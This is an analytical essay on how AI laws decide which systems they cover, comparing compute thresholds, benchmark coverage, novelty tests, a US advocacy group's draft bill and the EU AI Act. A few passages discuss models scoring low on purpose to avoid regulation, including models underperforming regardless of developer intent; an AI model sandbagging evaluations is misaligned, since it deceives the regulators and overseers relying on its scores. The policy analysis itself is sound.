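# Fixed task lists and tests of novelty as triggers for AI regulation

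## Regulatory triggers and two ways to measure generality

Laws on advanced AI usually apply to only some AI systems. A spam filter and a model that writes software both count as AI, but few legislators want to put the same duties on both. Such a law therefore needs a trigger, which is a condition that imposes duties or restrictions on a system or its developer once the system meets it. Typical duties are to publish a safety plan, test the system for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents.

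Many recent laws aim at general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of work, but generality has no obvious unit. One way to measure it is to count how many tasks on a fixed list the system can do. Another is to give the system tasks it cannot have practised and see how well it learns them. So far, legislators have mostly used the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model instead, because that number is easier to get and tends to rise with what the model can do.

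### What a trigger needs

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) describes two ways a trigger can err. A legal definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulation given the law's aim, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do. Judging whether a trigger covers too much or too little therefore depends on what the law is for, and people who disagree about that will disagree about the trigger too.

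Schuett traces these and other requirements to existing legal principles. EU law forbids measures that go further than their aim requires. Courts in the EU and the US expect people to be able to tell from the text whether a rule applies to them. Settling a particular case should also take little effort and rely on information that the people applying the law normally have. Schuett gives the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, as an example of a definition that fails this requirement, because no court could run it every time it had to decide whether something was AI. Any trigger that depends on testing a system has a version of this problem.

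California law includes similar requirements. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year, with the first review due by January 1, 2027. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the agency must consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them, how simple this is to determine, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it.

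Experts broadly agree with the legislature on this. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 specialists and scored agreement from −2 to 2. The statement with the most support was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). Respondents agreed nearly as strongly that conflicts of interest can distort how thresholds are set (1.54), and that thresholds should be future-proof, meaning frequently updated (1.47), and enforceable (1.46). The survey did not cover whether thresholds are a good idea, so it is better evidence about what a good threshold looks like than about whether to have one.

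Put together, these sources suggest a short list of requirements:

- Outsiders can verify it. A regulator or auditor can check whether a system has met the condition without relying on the developer's word.
- Developers can predict it. A company planning a model can work out in advance whether the law will apply.
- It is hard to game. A developer cannot escape the duties cheaply while keeping the abilities that the law is about.
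- Officials can update it. Someone has the authority to change the number or the test as the technology changes, and can do so quickly.
- It fires before harm. The duties start early enough to affect how the developer trains, tests or releases the system.

Some of these conflict with each other. If developers can predict a test perfectly, they know its contents, which makes it easier to game.

### Why current laws count training compute

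Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California and New York set theirs at 10^26, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining frontier model*. California's count includes later rounds of training as well as the original run.

Compute does well on most of the list above, which is the main argument for using it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, gives the case in detail. Developers have to book hardware before they start, so they estimate compute in advance and know early whether they will cross the threshold. Cloud providers already log chip-hours to bill their customers, which leaves records that an auditor could check. Compute is also expensive (estimates for developing Google's Gemini Ultra run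 from $70 million to $290 million), so a high threshold mostly spares universities and small firms. Compute also roughly tracks ability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its prediction error.

That last link is the weak point. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an overview of how statutes can define the most advanced models, describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. Because compute is two steps removed from risk, a compute threshold written into law can be a poor measure of the risk the law is meant to address.

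Part of the drift is towards under-inclusion. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold in about two and a half years, which equals the gap between the American and European thresholds. Developers can also stay under a threshold by training a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation) or by fine-tuning an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Or they can let a model do more computing each time it answers a question. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing compute thresholds and finds none that attaches a duty to this last kind of computing. It suggests that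 an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but even a much smaller gap would matter to a law with a fixed cutoff.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes over-inclusive over time, because computing gets cheaper and more developers can afford to cross it. Only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 had by the time *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* appeared. The law firm Orrick, in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), interprets California's annual review as a response to this problem. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, raised a similar objection in late 2026, when a federal bill drafted by Anthropic proposed a threshold of 10^25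 FLOP. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he objected that the threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of the leading models and would burden smaller developers. One could accept this argument about where to set the threshold and still think compute is the right thing to measure.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn reject the metric itself, arguing in *Beyond FLOPs* that compute rules will always be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. That seems right, but it is true of any proxy, and they also warn that a qualitative test with many parts would leave developers too unsure of their position. It is more useful to ask how large the errors are and how fast they grow. US export controls in the 1990s, which defined supercomputers by theoretical operations per second, are a discouraging precedent. Ordinary computers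 kept passing the threshold, the government kept raising it, and eventually the unit itself became largely meaningless. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the controls as ineffective at best for several years afterwards.

Regulators could measure what a system can do instead of relying on a proxy such as compute. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed were close to neutral on compute thresholds (0.28) but supported capability thresholds (1.13). They agreed just as strongly, however, that the limits of existing tests make capability thresholds hard to set and apply (1.21).

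A developer can only measure a model's abilities after training it, so a capability trigger comes too late to govern training, though it can still apply before release. There is no standard set of tests, and two evaluators using different methods may put the same model on different sides of the line. An outsider needs far more access to check a test result than to check a bill for chip-hours. It is also much harder to prove that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one. And once a score has legal consequences, a developer may train a model to do badly on purpose. For these reasons, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends compute as a first filter, followed by capability tests for the models it picks out. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, think that model-level rules are bound to be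 shallow and would rather regulate particular uses and their effects.

### Coverage of a fixed list

Suppose legislators want a capability trigger anyway. The simplest kind starts from a task suite, meaning a fixed, countable list of test tasks with a rule for scoring each one. Let the list have $n$ tasks. Write $s_i$ for the system's score on task $i$ and $t_i$ for the standard it has to reach. Coverage is then the share of tasks on which the score reaches the standard:

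$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge t_i]$$

The term in the sum equals 1 when the system passes the task and 0 when it fails. A coverage trigger applies the law to every system with $C$ at or above some cutoff, say 80%. If some tasks matter more than others, the drafters can give each task a weight $w_i$ and use the weighted share instead:

$$C_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[s_i \ge t_i]}{\sum_i w_i}$$

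The formula looks neutral, but most of what it will say about a system depends on choices that somebody makes before testing begins.

The choice of tasks can change which models a law covers. In an invented example, a list has 100 tasks, of which Model A passes 90 and Model B passes 70, so a cutoff of 80% covers A but not B. One of the tasks is translation, which B can do and A cannot. A drafter points out that translation is really many tasks and replaces the single entry with 22 language pairs, all of which B passes and A fails. The list now has 121 tasks, of which A passes 90 (74%) and B passes 91 (75%). B scores higher than A, and the law no longer covers either model, although neither has changed.

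No fact settles which version of the list is right. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) discusses this as a problem of granularity. When a social media platform uses a language model to translate messages, the use can be described as "social media", as "translation", or as predicting the next word of a text. Each description is accurate, but each gives a different count of the model's uses. The paper leans towards counting the functions that a system offers to outside users, but acknowledges that this is not fully rigorous either, since some functions are much broader than others.

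An older system, such as a program that screens loan applications, has a stated job, and evaluators can test it on past applications whose outcomes they know. General-purpose models have no such target, as Wang and colleagues point out, and the tasks in common benchmarks (standard test sets that researchers use to compare models) often look little like the work people give these models. Evaluators also can't sample from all tasks the way a pollster samples from a list of voters, because no list of all tasks exists. So 90% coverage of a fixed task list doesn't establish what share of all tasks a system can do.

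How the tasks should be weighted depends on what the law is for, and equal weights are also a choice. With equal weights, Model A could fail every task that involves hacking or dangerous pathogens and still score 90%, provided the list had no more than ten such tasks. It would be odd for a law meant to prevent catastrophes to cover that model, though A may be exactly the right model to cover if the law is meant to track effects on employment.

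Pass marks can make coverage jump from one version of a model to the next. Many tasks are chains of steps in which a single mistake ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability $q$, given that the earlier ones went well, it completes an $r$-step task with probability $q^r$. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) uses this formula to explain why all-or-nothing scoring can turn steady progress into an apparent jump. With ten steps, a model that is 90% reliable per step finishes the task 35% of the time. At 95% it finishes 60% of the time, and at 99% about 90%. If passing requires success in half of all attempts, the model passes once its per-step reliability reaches about 93%. When many tasks on a list have similar lengths, a modest improvement can push a model over many pass marks at once.

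A jump in an all-or-nothing score can reflect a real change in the outcomes that matter, so a smoother measure is not necessarily better for legislation. In a passage quoted in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, Anderljung and others observe that what matters about a self-driving car is how often it crashes, and that a mathematics answer is either right or wrong. Similarly, a model that completes a cyberattack 60% of the time poses a different problem from one that nearly completes it. The drawback is that a developer may not foresee the jump.

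Fixed lists also become less useful as triggers over time, through saturation and contamination. A test is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. A trigger based on a saturated test still applies to each new model, including cheap and ordinary ones, and does not help legislators identify the unusual ones. A test is contaminated when its questions or answers, or close copies of them, appear in a system's training data. Contamination raises the system's score without raising its ability, so a contaminated model can set off a trigger that its real abilities would not.

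### Performance on unfamiliar tasks

The alternative is a novelty test, which measures how well a system handles tasks it cannot have practised. François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI tests, goes further and defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

This fits one of the main reasons for regulating the most advanced models separately. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that such models are likely to have abilities that nobody can readily predict, and suggests that a law could distinguish between well-understood and poorly understood systems. US chemicals law does something similar. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps an inventory of known substances, and anything not on it is treated as new and needs permission. A task list can only contain what its drafters thought of, so it is poorly suited to catching unexpected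 abilities. A novelty test might do better if systems that learn quickly on the test also quickly learn things that matter outside it. That link needs evidence, and it could turn out to be false for a particular test.

Discussions of this approach often run together three things that can come apart:

- A novelty test uses new tasks. It can be entirely rigid in other respects, with every system getting the same ten puzzles in the same order.
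- An adaptive test chooses each question in the light of the answers so far, as some computerised school exams do when they follow a right answer with a harder question. Its questions can come from a bank that is decades old. The benefit is a more precise score from fewer questions.
- Open-endedness is the continued production of things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. Here the novelty is in what the system produces. There may be no test questions at all, only a stream of results, such as mathematical proofs, that somebody has to judge.

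A system could score well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, a program that keeps finding new theorems in one narrow area of mathematics produces novelty, but it may be unable to learn a simple card game.

Evaluators write ten tasks that are not on the original list of 100, give each of the two invented models a fixed number of practice attempts, and count the tasks on which it then reaches the pass mark. Model A learns 2 of the ten and Model B learns 8.

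| Trigger | Model A (90 of 100 listed, 2 of 10 new) | Model B (70 of 100 listed, 8 of 10 new) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of at least 80% | Caught | Missed |
| At least 5 of 10 new tasks | Missed | Caught |
| Either condition | Caught | Caught |
| Both conditions | Missed | Missed |

The two measures lead to opposite results, and which result is wrong depends on the aim of the law. If legislators care about what people can do with a model on the day of its release, and the task list represents that fairly, then A is the more capable system and the novelty trigger wrongly excludes it. If they care about abilities that might appear later, B is the greater concern. B scored 70% on the day of the test, but users may soon raise that figure by giving it examples and practice, while A's 90% may owe much to training on very similar tasks. A law that accepts either condition avoids choosing between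 these aims but covers more systems, some of them needlessly. Requiring both conditions would exempt A and B, even though both are rather capable.

As regulatory triggers, novelty tests have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses to training compute. They are hard to pass by memorising, which protects against contamination, though a developer could still train a model to fail on purpose. Developers cannot work out the result in advance, because the tasks have to stay secret until the test. Tasks may also leak into training data after a round of testing, so officials need a steady supply of new ones and some way to show that each year's set is as hard as the last.

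Using few tasks makes this worse. Suppose a model would learn 40% of the tasks the evaluators could have written. On a random draw of ten, it would still reach the threshold of five about 37% of the time by luck. With 100 new tasks and a threshold of 50, the chance falls below 3%, but the evaluators have to write 100 new tasks for every round of testing.

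## A draft US law that used benchmark scores as its trigger

Between 2023 and 2025 the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, DC, drafted several versions of a law on advanced AI. The early versions relied partly on test scores to decide which systems the law would cover. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* (Larsen, 2023) described a plan for a federal authority that would license advanced AI systems, monitor hardware and have the power to shut down development in an emergency. The group's first definition of the systems that would need a license included a score of 70% on an exam called MMLU.

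### The 70% line of 2023

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam for language models that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020. *Understanding Benchmarks and Motivating Evaluations* notes that it covers 57 subjects, ranging from school mathematics to law and medicine. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, scored 43.9%. Developers soon began quoting MMLU scores when they released models, and TIME later described MMLU as perhaps the most popular benchmark.

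The score is an average over about 14,000 questions. Individual subjects have no pass mark, so a model can make up for a poor score in mathematics with a good one in history. Each question has four options, so guessing alone earns about 25%. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is $k + (1-k)/4$. A score of 70% therefore corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers, and 80% to knowing about 73%. The exam tests knowledge and some reasoning, but no question requires a model to carry out a cyberattack or any other long task.

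Under the 2023 definition, a model counted as "frontier AI" if it met any one of several criteria. Besides benchmark scores, the criteria covered the cost of training, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and the amount of training text, for which the cutoff was a trillion tokens (pieces of words).

When the Center for AI Policy announced its plans on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that dozens of models already scored above 70% and were "laughably far from threats". The models were fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, which Meta had released that July for anyone to download and modify. Another commenter pointed out that the trillion-token criterion would cover nearly every language model from the previous six months.

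Larsen, the group's executive director, replied that the line was "deliberately set well before catastrophe". It marked the models that the government would have the authority to refuse, and Larsen thought probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe. The number came from Llama 2, which scored 68.9%. Larsen thought regulating anything weaker was fairly pointless, since people could use Llama 2 instead, but that someone might be able to build a stronger model into something dangerous. Larsen gave way on other points. The group dropped the criterion about training text, promised to exempt existing open models, and planned a lower tier with only reporting requirements.

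Having authority over a model is different from restricting it, and this fairly answers part of the objection. A wide definition does little harm if most models are approved quickly, but it still creates work. A search for Llama 2 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face returned more than 3,000 models at the time, and one critic predicted that an agency with thousands of requests would either become a nuisance to everyone or approve everything.

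A bigger problem is that Larsen's reason for choosing 70% implies that the threshold should always sit just above the best freely available model. Larsen accepted that the group might have to raise the threshold before any law passed, but it might also need raising every few months afterward.

### The 80% line of 2024

The group published a full draft in April 2024, which it announced in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, went through it section by section. The draft sorted AI systems into four tiers of concern, and a developer would have moved through them roughly like this:

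1. A system whose final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP started in the low-concern tier, which had no restrictions.
2. At 10^24 FLOP or more, a system was of medium concern. Its developer had to register a training plan, stating the purpose of the system, the maximum compute, the location and the final scores on benchmarks that the agency selected.
3. The developer then had to test the system every month.
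4. If the system reached 80% on any benchmark on a list in the bill, the developer had to report this and stop training. The system was now of high concern.
5. To go on, the developer needed a permit. Hardware, training, possession of the model's weights (its trained parameters) and deployment each required a separate one, and a panel of three officials had 60 days to evaluate each application.

The draft left it to the new agency to define the fourth tier, for extremely high-concern systems. Mowshowitz cites the list of benchmarks by its section number and doesn't name the tests, so the dates below for the 80% line assume that the list included MMLU.

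Monthly testing was a sensible response to the problem that capability triggers usually come too late to govern training. A developer that tests a partly trained model can find out that it has crossed the threshold in time to stop the rest of the training. But a three-month run includes only about three tests, and a model that crosses the threshold just after one of them can train for another four weeks before the next.

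The word "any" also matters a great deal. Writing $b_j$ for the score on benchmark $j$, the trigger fires when

$$\max_j b_j \ge 80\%$$

so the easiest benchmark on the list effectively sets the standard. Adding a benchmark can only bring in more systems. With a coverage trigger, by contrast, adding tasks can push a system out. The "any" rule is harder to escape, since a developer has to keep every score down, but one badly chosen test is enough to make it over-inclusive. That would have been a serious fault in a law that made developers stop work. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the whole permit scheme an unconstitutional prior restraint.

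### Which models the two lines would have caught

The scores below are ones that developers published, except for GPT-3's, which comes from the exam's creators.

| Model | Date of score | MMLU | 70% line | 80% line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | September 2020 | 43.9% | Missed | Missed |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2023 | 70.0% | On the line | Missed |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86.4% | Caught | Caught |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 68.9% | Missed | Missed |
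| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 82.0% | Caught | Caught |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 82.0% | Caught | Caught |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 84.8% | Caught | Caught |

In the spring of 2023, an 80% threshold would have separated GPT-4 from nearly every other model. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, a year before the Center for AI Policy launched, and the law could have interrupted that training only if it had already been in force. The threshold was almost out of date when the group published it. Nine days later, Meta released Llama 3 70B, which anyone could download and which scored 82%. Three months after that, OpenAI's budget model also scored above 80%.

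The draft's compute threshold could also have missed capable small models, such as Microsoft's Phi-4. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Llama 2 70B, with five times the parameters and a fifth of the tokens, has the same estimate. Both are below 10^24, so the draft would initially have placed both in the low-concern tier, where nobody had to test them, even though Phi-4 scored about 16 points higher. Differences in test setup probably explain a little of that difference, and better training data, much of it written by larger models, probably explains more. Checking compute before capability saves effort, but it lets through efficient models that a capability test could have caught.

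### The incentive to score low

Developers normally want high benchmark scores, which they use to attract customers, investors and staff, but a legal trigger gives them a reason to want low ones. A small change can be enough. A model that scores 82% would fall just below 80% if it gave wrong answers to one in forty of the questions it now gets right.

The 2024 draft would have made it a misdemeanour to intentionally sabotage a benchmark score to get less regulatory scrutiny, with a penalty of six months to a year plus fines. Mowshowitz thought it should be a felony, like knowingly making false statements on a permit application, because he saw the two offences as equivalent.

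Developers can lower a score in ways that look innocent, and a harsher penalty would not make the offence easier to prove. In July 2024, Meta published two MMLU results for its Llama 3.1 8B model. The model scored 69.4% when it saw five worked examples and answered directly, and 73.0% when it saw no examples but could reason step by step first. Both methods are standard, but the two scores fall on opposite sides of the 2023 cutoff, so a developer could report the lower one without sabotaging anything. Removing exam questions from the training data is good practice, and it also tends to lower a score. A law with a numerical cutoff therefore has to specify the test setup or say that the highest score under any reasonable setup counts.

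Officials can partly check the scores a company reports against public rankings. If a company advertises 86% and reports 79% to the agency, an official can ask why. But a company could avoid the question by advertising its scores on tests that are not on the list. The check also does not work for a model still in training, when the monthly tests matter most, because the company has not advertised any scores yet. Models can also underperform on tests regardless of what their developers intend.

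### Moving the line

The 2024 draft required the head of the new agency to review the high-concern thresholds by September 1 each year and fix any that were not adequate. Mowshowitz noticed that the head had to correct thresholds that were too weak but not ones that had become unnecessary, and suggested the wording "adequate and necessary" instead. This change is important because a fixed score on an ageing test mostly goes wrong by covering too many systems.

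Scores can also rise a lot between annual reviews. The score of Meta's best open model rose from 68.9% to 82.0% in the nine months between Llama 2 and Llama 3. And a review only starts the legal process. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a US agency that wants to change a rule usually has to publish the proposal, take comments and respond to them, which can take from several months to several years. White House review of major rules typically adds several more months. Congress can shorten this process by setting deadlines or waiving steps. It would also need to state clearly that the agency may change the definition, because since 2024 courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Without such provisions, a threshold reviewed in September might not change before the next review was due.

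One commenter on the Center for AI Policy's 2023 announcement proposed setting the threshold at a percentage of the best current score, so that it would rise as AI improved. An agency would choose the tests and the percentage once a year, or sooner in an emergency, after consulting the large AI companies, academics and open-source developers. The agency could also list dangerous abilities that would trigger regulation automatically.

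If the cutoff is a share $p$ of the best score $s^*$, the law covers every model that scores at least $p\,s^*$. With $p$ at 90% and GPT-4's 86.4% as the best score, the cutoff is about 78%, which covers GPT-4 but not GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. That is a much better fit than 70%. By late 2024, however, OpenAI's o1 scored about 92%, which raises the cutoff to 83%, and Phi-4, a small model, scores above that. As the test saturates, other models' scores get closer to the best ones. Comparing errors would help for a while, since Phi-4 made nearly twice as many as o1, but eventually the agency needs a harder test.

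A percentage rule is somewhat harder to game than a fixed line. If a leading developer holds its score down, the line drops too, unless a rival has a similar score. In that case, the developer has to score visibly lower than the rival to escape the rule. But developers would find a percentage rule harder to predict, because the line depends on what their competitors release.

A more serious problem is that a model's danger doesn't depend on how it compares with other models. A model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after a better model comes out, but a percentage rule would eventually stop covering it. The rule would also always cover at least one model, however harmless the best models were. It suits a law aimed at unfamiliar systems, as does the EU AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models. The commenter's separate list of abilities is more useful for known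 dangers.

The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and also models trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect them to perform as well as a 10^26-FLOP model from 2024 on commonly used benchmarks. This avoided naming a test that would go out of date. But the largest known training runs were then about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, so there was no known model of that size to compare with. Legislators later removed the benchmark clause, which had widened the bill's coverage, and narrowed the coverage further by adding a condition that training cost more than $100 million.

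The Center for AI Policy also switched to a spending threshold. Its Responsible AI Act of 2025 kept the federal office, deployment permits, liability rules and emergency powers, and required an independent audit before a permit. The group's summary describes an exemption for developers who spend less than $1 billion on training and mentions no benchmark score (Center for AI Policy, 2025). The group has since run out of funding and ceased most of its operations. A spending threshold is easy to predict, and a model cannot avoid it by answering questions badly. This one would have exempted the hobbyists who fine-tuned Llama 2, but it might also have exempted much larger developers. Even at the highest cost estimate for Gemini Ultra, a company could have developed three such models and stayed under the threshold.

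## How the EU AI Act defines generality and high-impact capabilities

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) uses phrases such as "significant generality", plus a compute figure, and leaves officials to decide how to measure the rest. It contains no benchmark scores, unlike the American draft, which had a list of tests and a pass mark.

The Act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose AI models. The provider of such a model, usually the company that developed it, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some of these models also count as having systemic risk. Only general-purpose models can fall into this legal category, however dangerous other models are. According to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks,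 report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

### Significant generality and a wide range of tasks

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model, in point 63, as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can form part of a variety of other systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

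The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model includes being able to competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This is a coverage trigger without numbers. "Distinct" determines which tasks go on the list, "competently" determines how well a model must do them, and "a wide range" determines how many it must do. The Act defines none of these words, so a lawyer could still argue about whether translation is one task or 22.

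It is also unclear what "significant generality" adds. It might be a further requirement, such as the ability to cope with unfamiliar work, or it might just sum up the range of tasks. The recitals, explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, help only a little. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that Recital 97 restates the definition. Under Recital 98, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of the data from other parts. But this test measures size, and a developer could train a model of any size on a single subject.

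### High-impact capabilities

A general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which point 64 defines as abilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models on record. This standard has no fixed level. Because the Act excludes models still in development from the definition of a general-purpose model, it probably excludes them from the comparison too. A company's strongest internal model would then not raise the standard until the company released it.

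The European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out two ways for a model to enter the systemic-risk class:

- The model has high-impact capabilities, as evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks".
- The Commission designates it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, because its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of such models.

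The article then adds a shortcut. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.

In principle, a model trained with half that much compute enters the class as soon as its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, without any decision by the Commission. But its provider would have to conclude this using tests and a capability threshold that Article 51 does not specify, and few companies are likely to do so voluntarily. The compute figure is the only part of the article that a provider can apply without judging capabilities, so it probably accounts for most classifications.

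### Both measures in Annex XIII

When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the training compute, the types of input and output, the results of benchmarks and evaluations, the model's reach in the EU market, and the number of registered end users.

The criterion on benchmarks, point (e), includes "the number of tasks without additional training, adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks". A law in force therefore includes both coverage and novelty in one criterion. Point (e) also lists the model's autonomy, its scalability and the tools it can use. European Commission officials write in a set of answers about AI agents that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

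The annex has no weights or pass marks for these measures, and no rule on whether a high score on one makes up for a low score on another. Of the two invented models from earlier, A completed 90 of 100 listed tasks and 2 of 10 new ones, while B completed 70 and 8. The Commission could cite point (e) to support designating A, B, both or neither. The annex's only numerical cutoff is for reach, which the Commission presumes to be high once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

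The wording also leaves the boundary between the two measures unclear. Users often teach a language model a new task by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which does not change the model's parameters. An evaluator could reasonably count the result as a task the model does "without additional training", as evidence that it adapts well to new tasks, or as both.

A list of considerations is a sensible basis for deciding whether to regulate one model. Officials can consider all the evidence together, and a developer cannot avoid regulation because its model fails a particular test. But the list would make a poor general trigger, because a company planning a model cannot work out in advance whether the model would be covered.

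### The 2023 choice between benchmarks and compute

Legislators could have sorted models mainly by benchmark results. Google argued for this in October 2023, in a paper called *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, while the Parliament and the Council (which represents the member states) were negotiating the final text. The proposals then under discussion would have sorted models by training compute, training data and number of users.

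Google objected to using compute because it tracks ability only while the model design, training algorithm and dataset stay the same, and developers constantly change all three. It cited small models, such as Mistral 7B, that performed surprisingly well. Google also objected to counting users, because nobody knows the number until after release, and a model with few users can still do great harm if those users make decisions in critical sectors. It argued that regulators should instead test performance, much as they crash-test cars rather than assess how the cars were made.

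The comparison with crash tests is only partly right, because a crash test measures something close to the harm itself, whereas a benchmark usually measures an ability that may or may not lead to harm. Google acknowledged elsewhere in the paper that capabilities differ from risk. It also considered it an advantage that benchmarks take account of a model's safety features, but this can be a drawback for a trigger. A model that refuses dangerous requests may score low on a test of dangerous abilities, and someone who downloads it may later be able to remove the refusals.

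The same paper warned against writing the tests into the law. It argued that if legislators had already fixed specific tools for measuring capability, "it seems certain that those would have been outdated already today". Google wanted the Act to state the aim and leave the tests and thresholds to voluntary codes that experts and companies could update. It also opposed a separate tier for widely used general-purpose systems and preferred to regulate only high-risk applications. Together, these recommendations would have left very little in the Act that could bind a company like Google, which is a reason to read them carefully but not to dismiss them.

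The final text goes against Google's position on compute but is consistent with its warning about benchmarks, since Article 51 mentions benchmarks without naming any. What happened to the Center for AI Policy's 80% threshold suggests that the warning was right. The Act's compute figure has also become dated, but more slowly, and developers can at least tell whether they are above or below it.

### What the Commission uses in place of generality

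In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines to help providers determine whether their models were general-purpose. Like the legislators, it used compute as a measure. Under the main test quoted by Qureshi and colleagues, which the guidelines call an indicative criterion, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio), or images or video from text.

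Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the final version with an earlier draft, which put the figure at 10^22. By the usual estimate from parameters and tokens, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^22 FLOP after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^23 after about 17 trillion. The final figure of 10^23 therefore excludes many models of the size that recital 98 describes, unless their developers trained them on a very large amount of text. Microsoft's Phi-4, at roughly 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, is well above the threshold for general-purpose models and far below the one for systemic risk.

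The criterion is only indicative, because a model can meet it and still be too narrow to fit the definition. The guidelines give the example of a model that generates speech in the form of song lyrics and can do little else. They also exclude models for chess, video games, weather patterns and physical systems.

The Commission relies on language instead of counting tasks or testing a model on new ones. It reasons that models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that "No other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities." (A modality is a type of input or output, such as text or images.) Language is a good proxy for generality in chatbots and similar systems, and it is easy to check, since an official can find out in minutes whether a model writes text. It is a less reliable proxy for some other models. A model that only turns descriptions into pictures meets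 the criterion, although it may do fewer distinct things than some scientific models that don't meet it.

### ESM3, a general model of proteins

ESM3, one of those scientific models, was built by the company EvolutionaryScale to work with a protein's amino acid chain, three-dimensional shape and biological function. A user supplies some of this information and the model fills in the rest. With that one method it can invent new proteins, predict the shape of a known chain, find a chain that would fold into a given shape, label what a protein does, and improve a design over several rounds, but it cannot read or write ordinary sentences.

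Whether ESM3 performs "a wide range of distinct tasks" depends on how one counts. At one extreme, it performs a single task, filling in missing protein data. The Act therefore faces El-Mhamdi and colleagues' problem of granularity, which counting does not solve. ESM3 differs from a language model in the range of subjects it covers. It might do well on a list of 100 protein problems but would score about zero on a list drawn from office work.

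Qureshi and colleagues think the Act should cover ESM3 but conclude that it currently doesn't in any meaningful way. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the pathogen, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. These are subjective judgements that nobody has tested in experiments, and the paper cites other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real risk.

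There are legal arguments for and against applying the rules to ESM3. In favor, ESM3 has more than a billion parameters, and other software can build on its output. Annex XIII also gives biological sequences as an example of a type of input or output, but the drafters may have had in mind language models that can also handle such sequences. Against, recital 99 gives text, audio, images and video as its examples, and the guidelines require language. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but a provider that follows them has little reason to think that the rules apply to ESM3.

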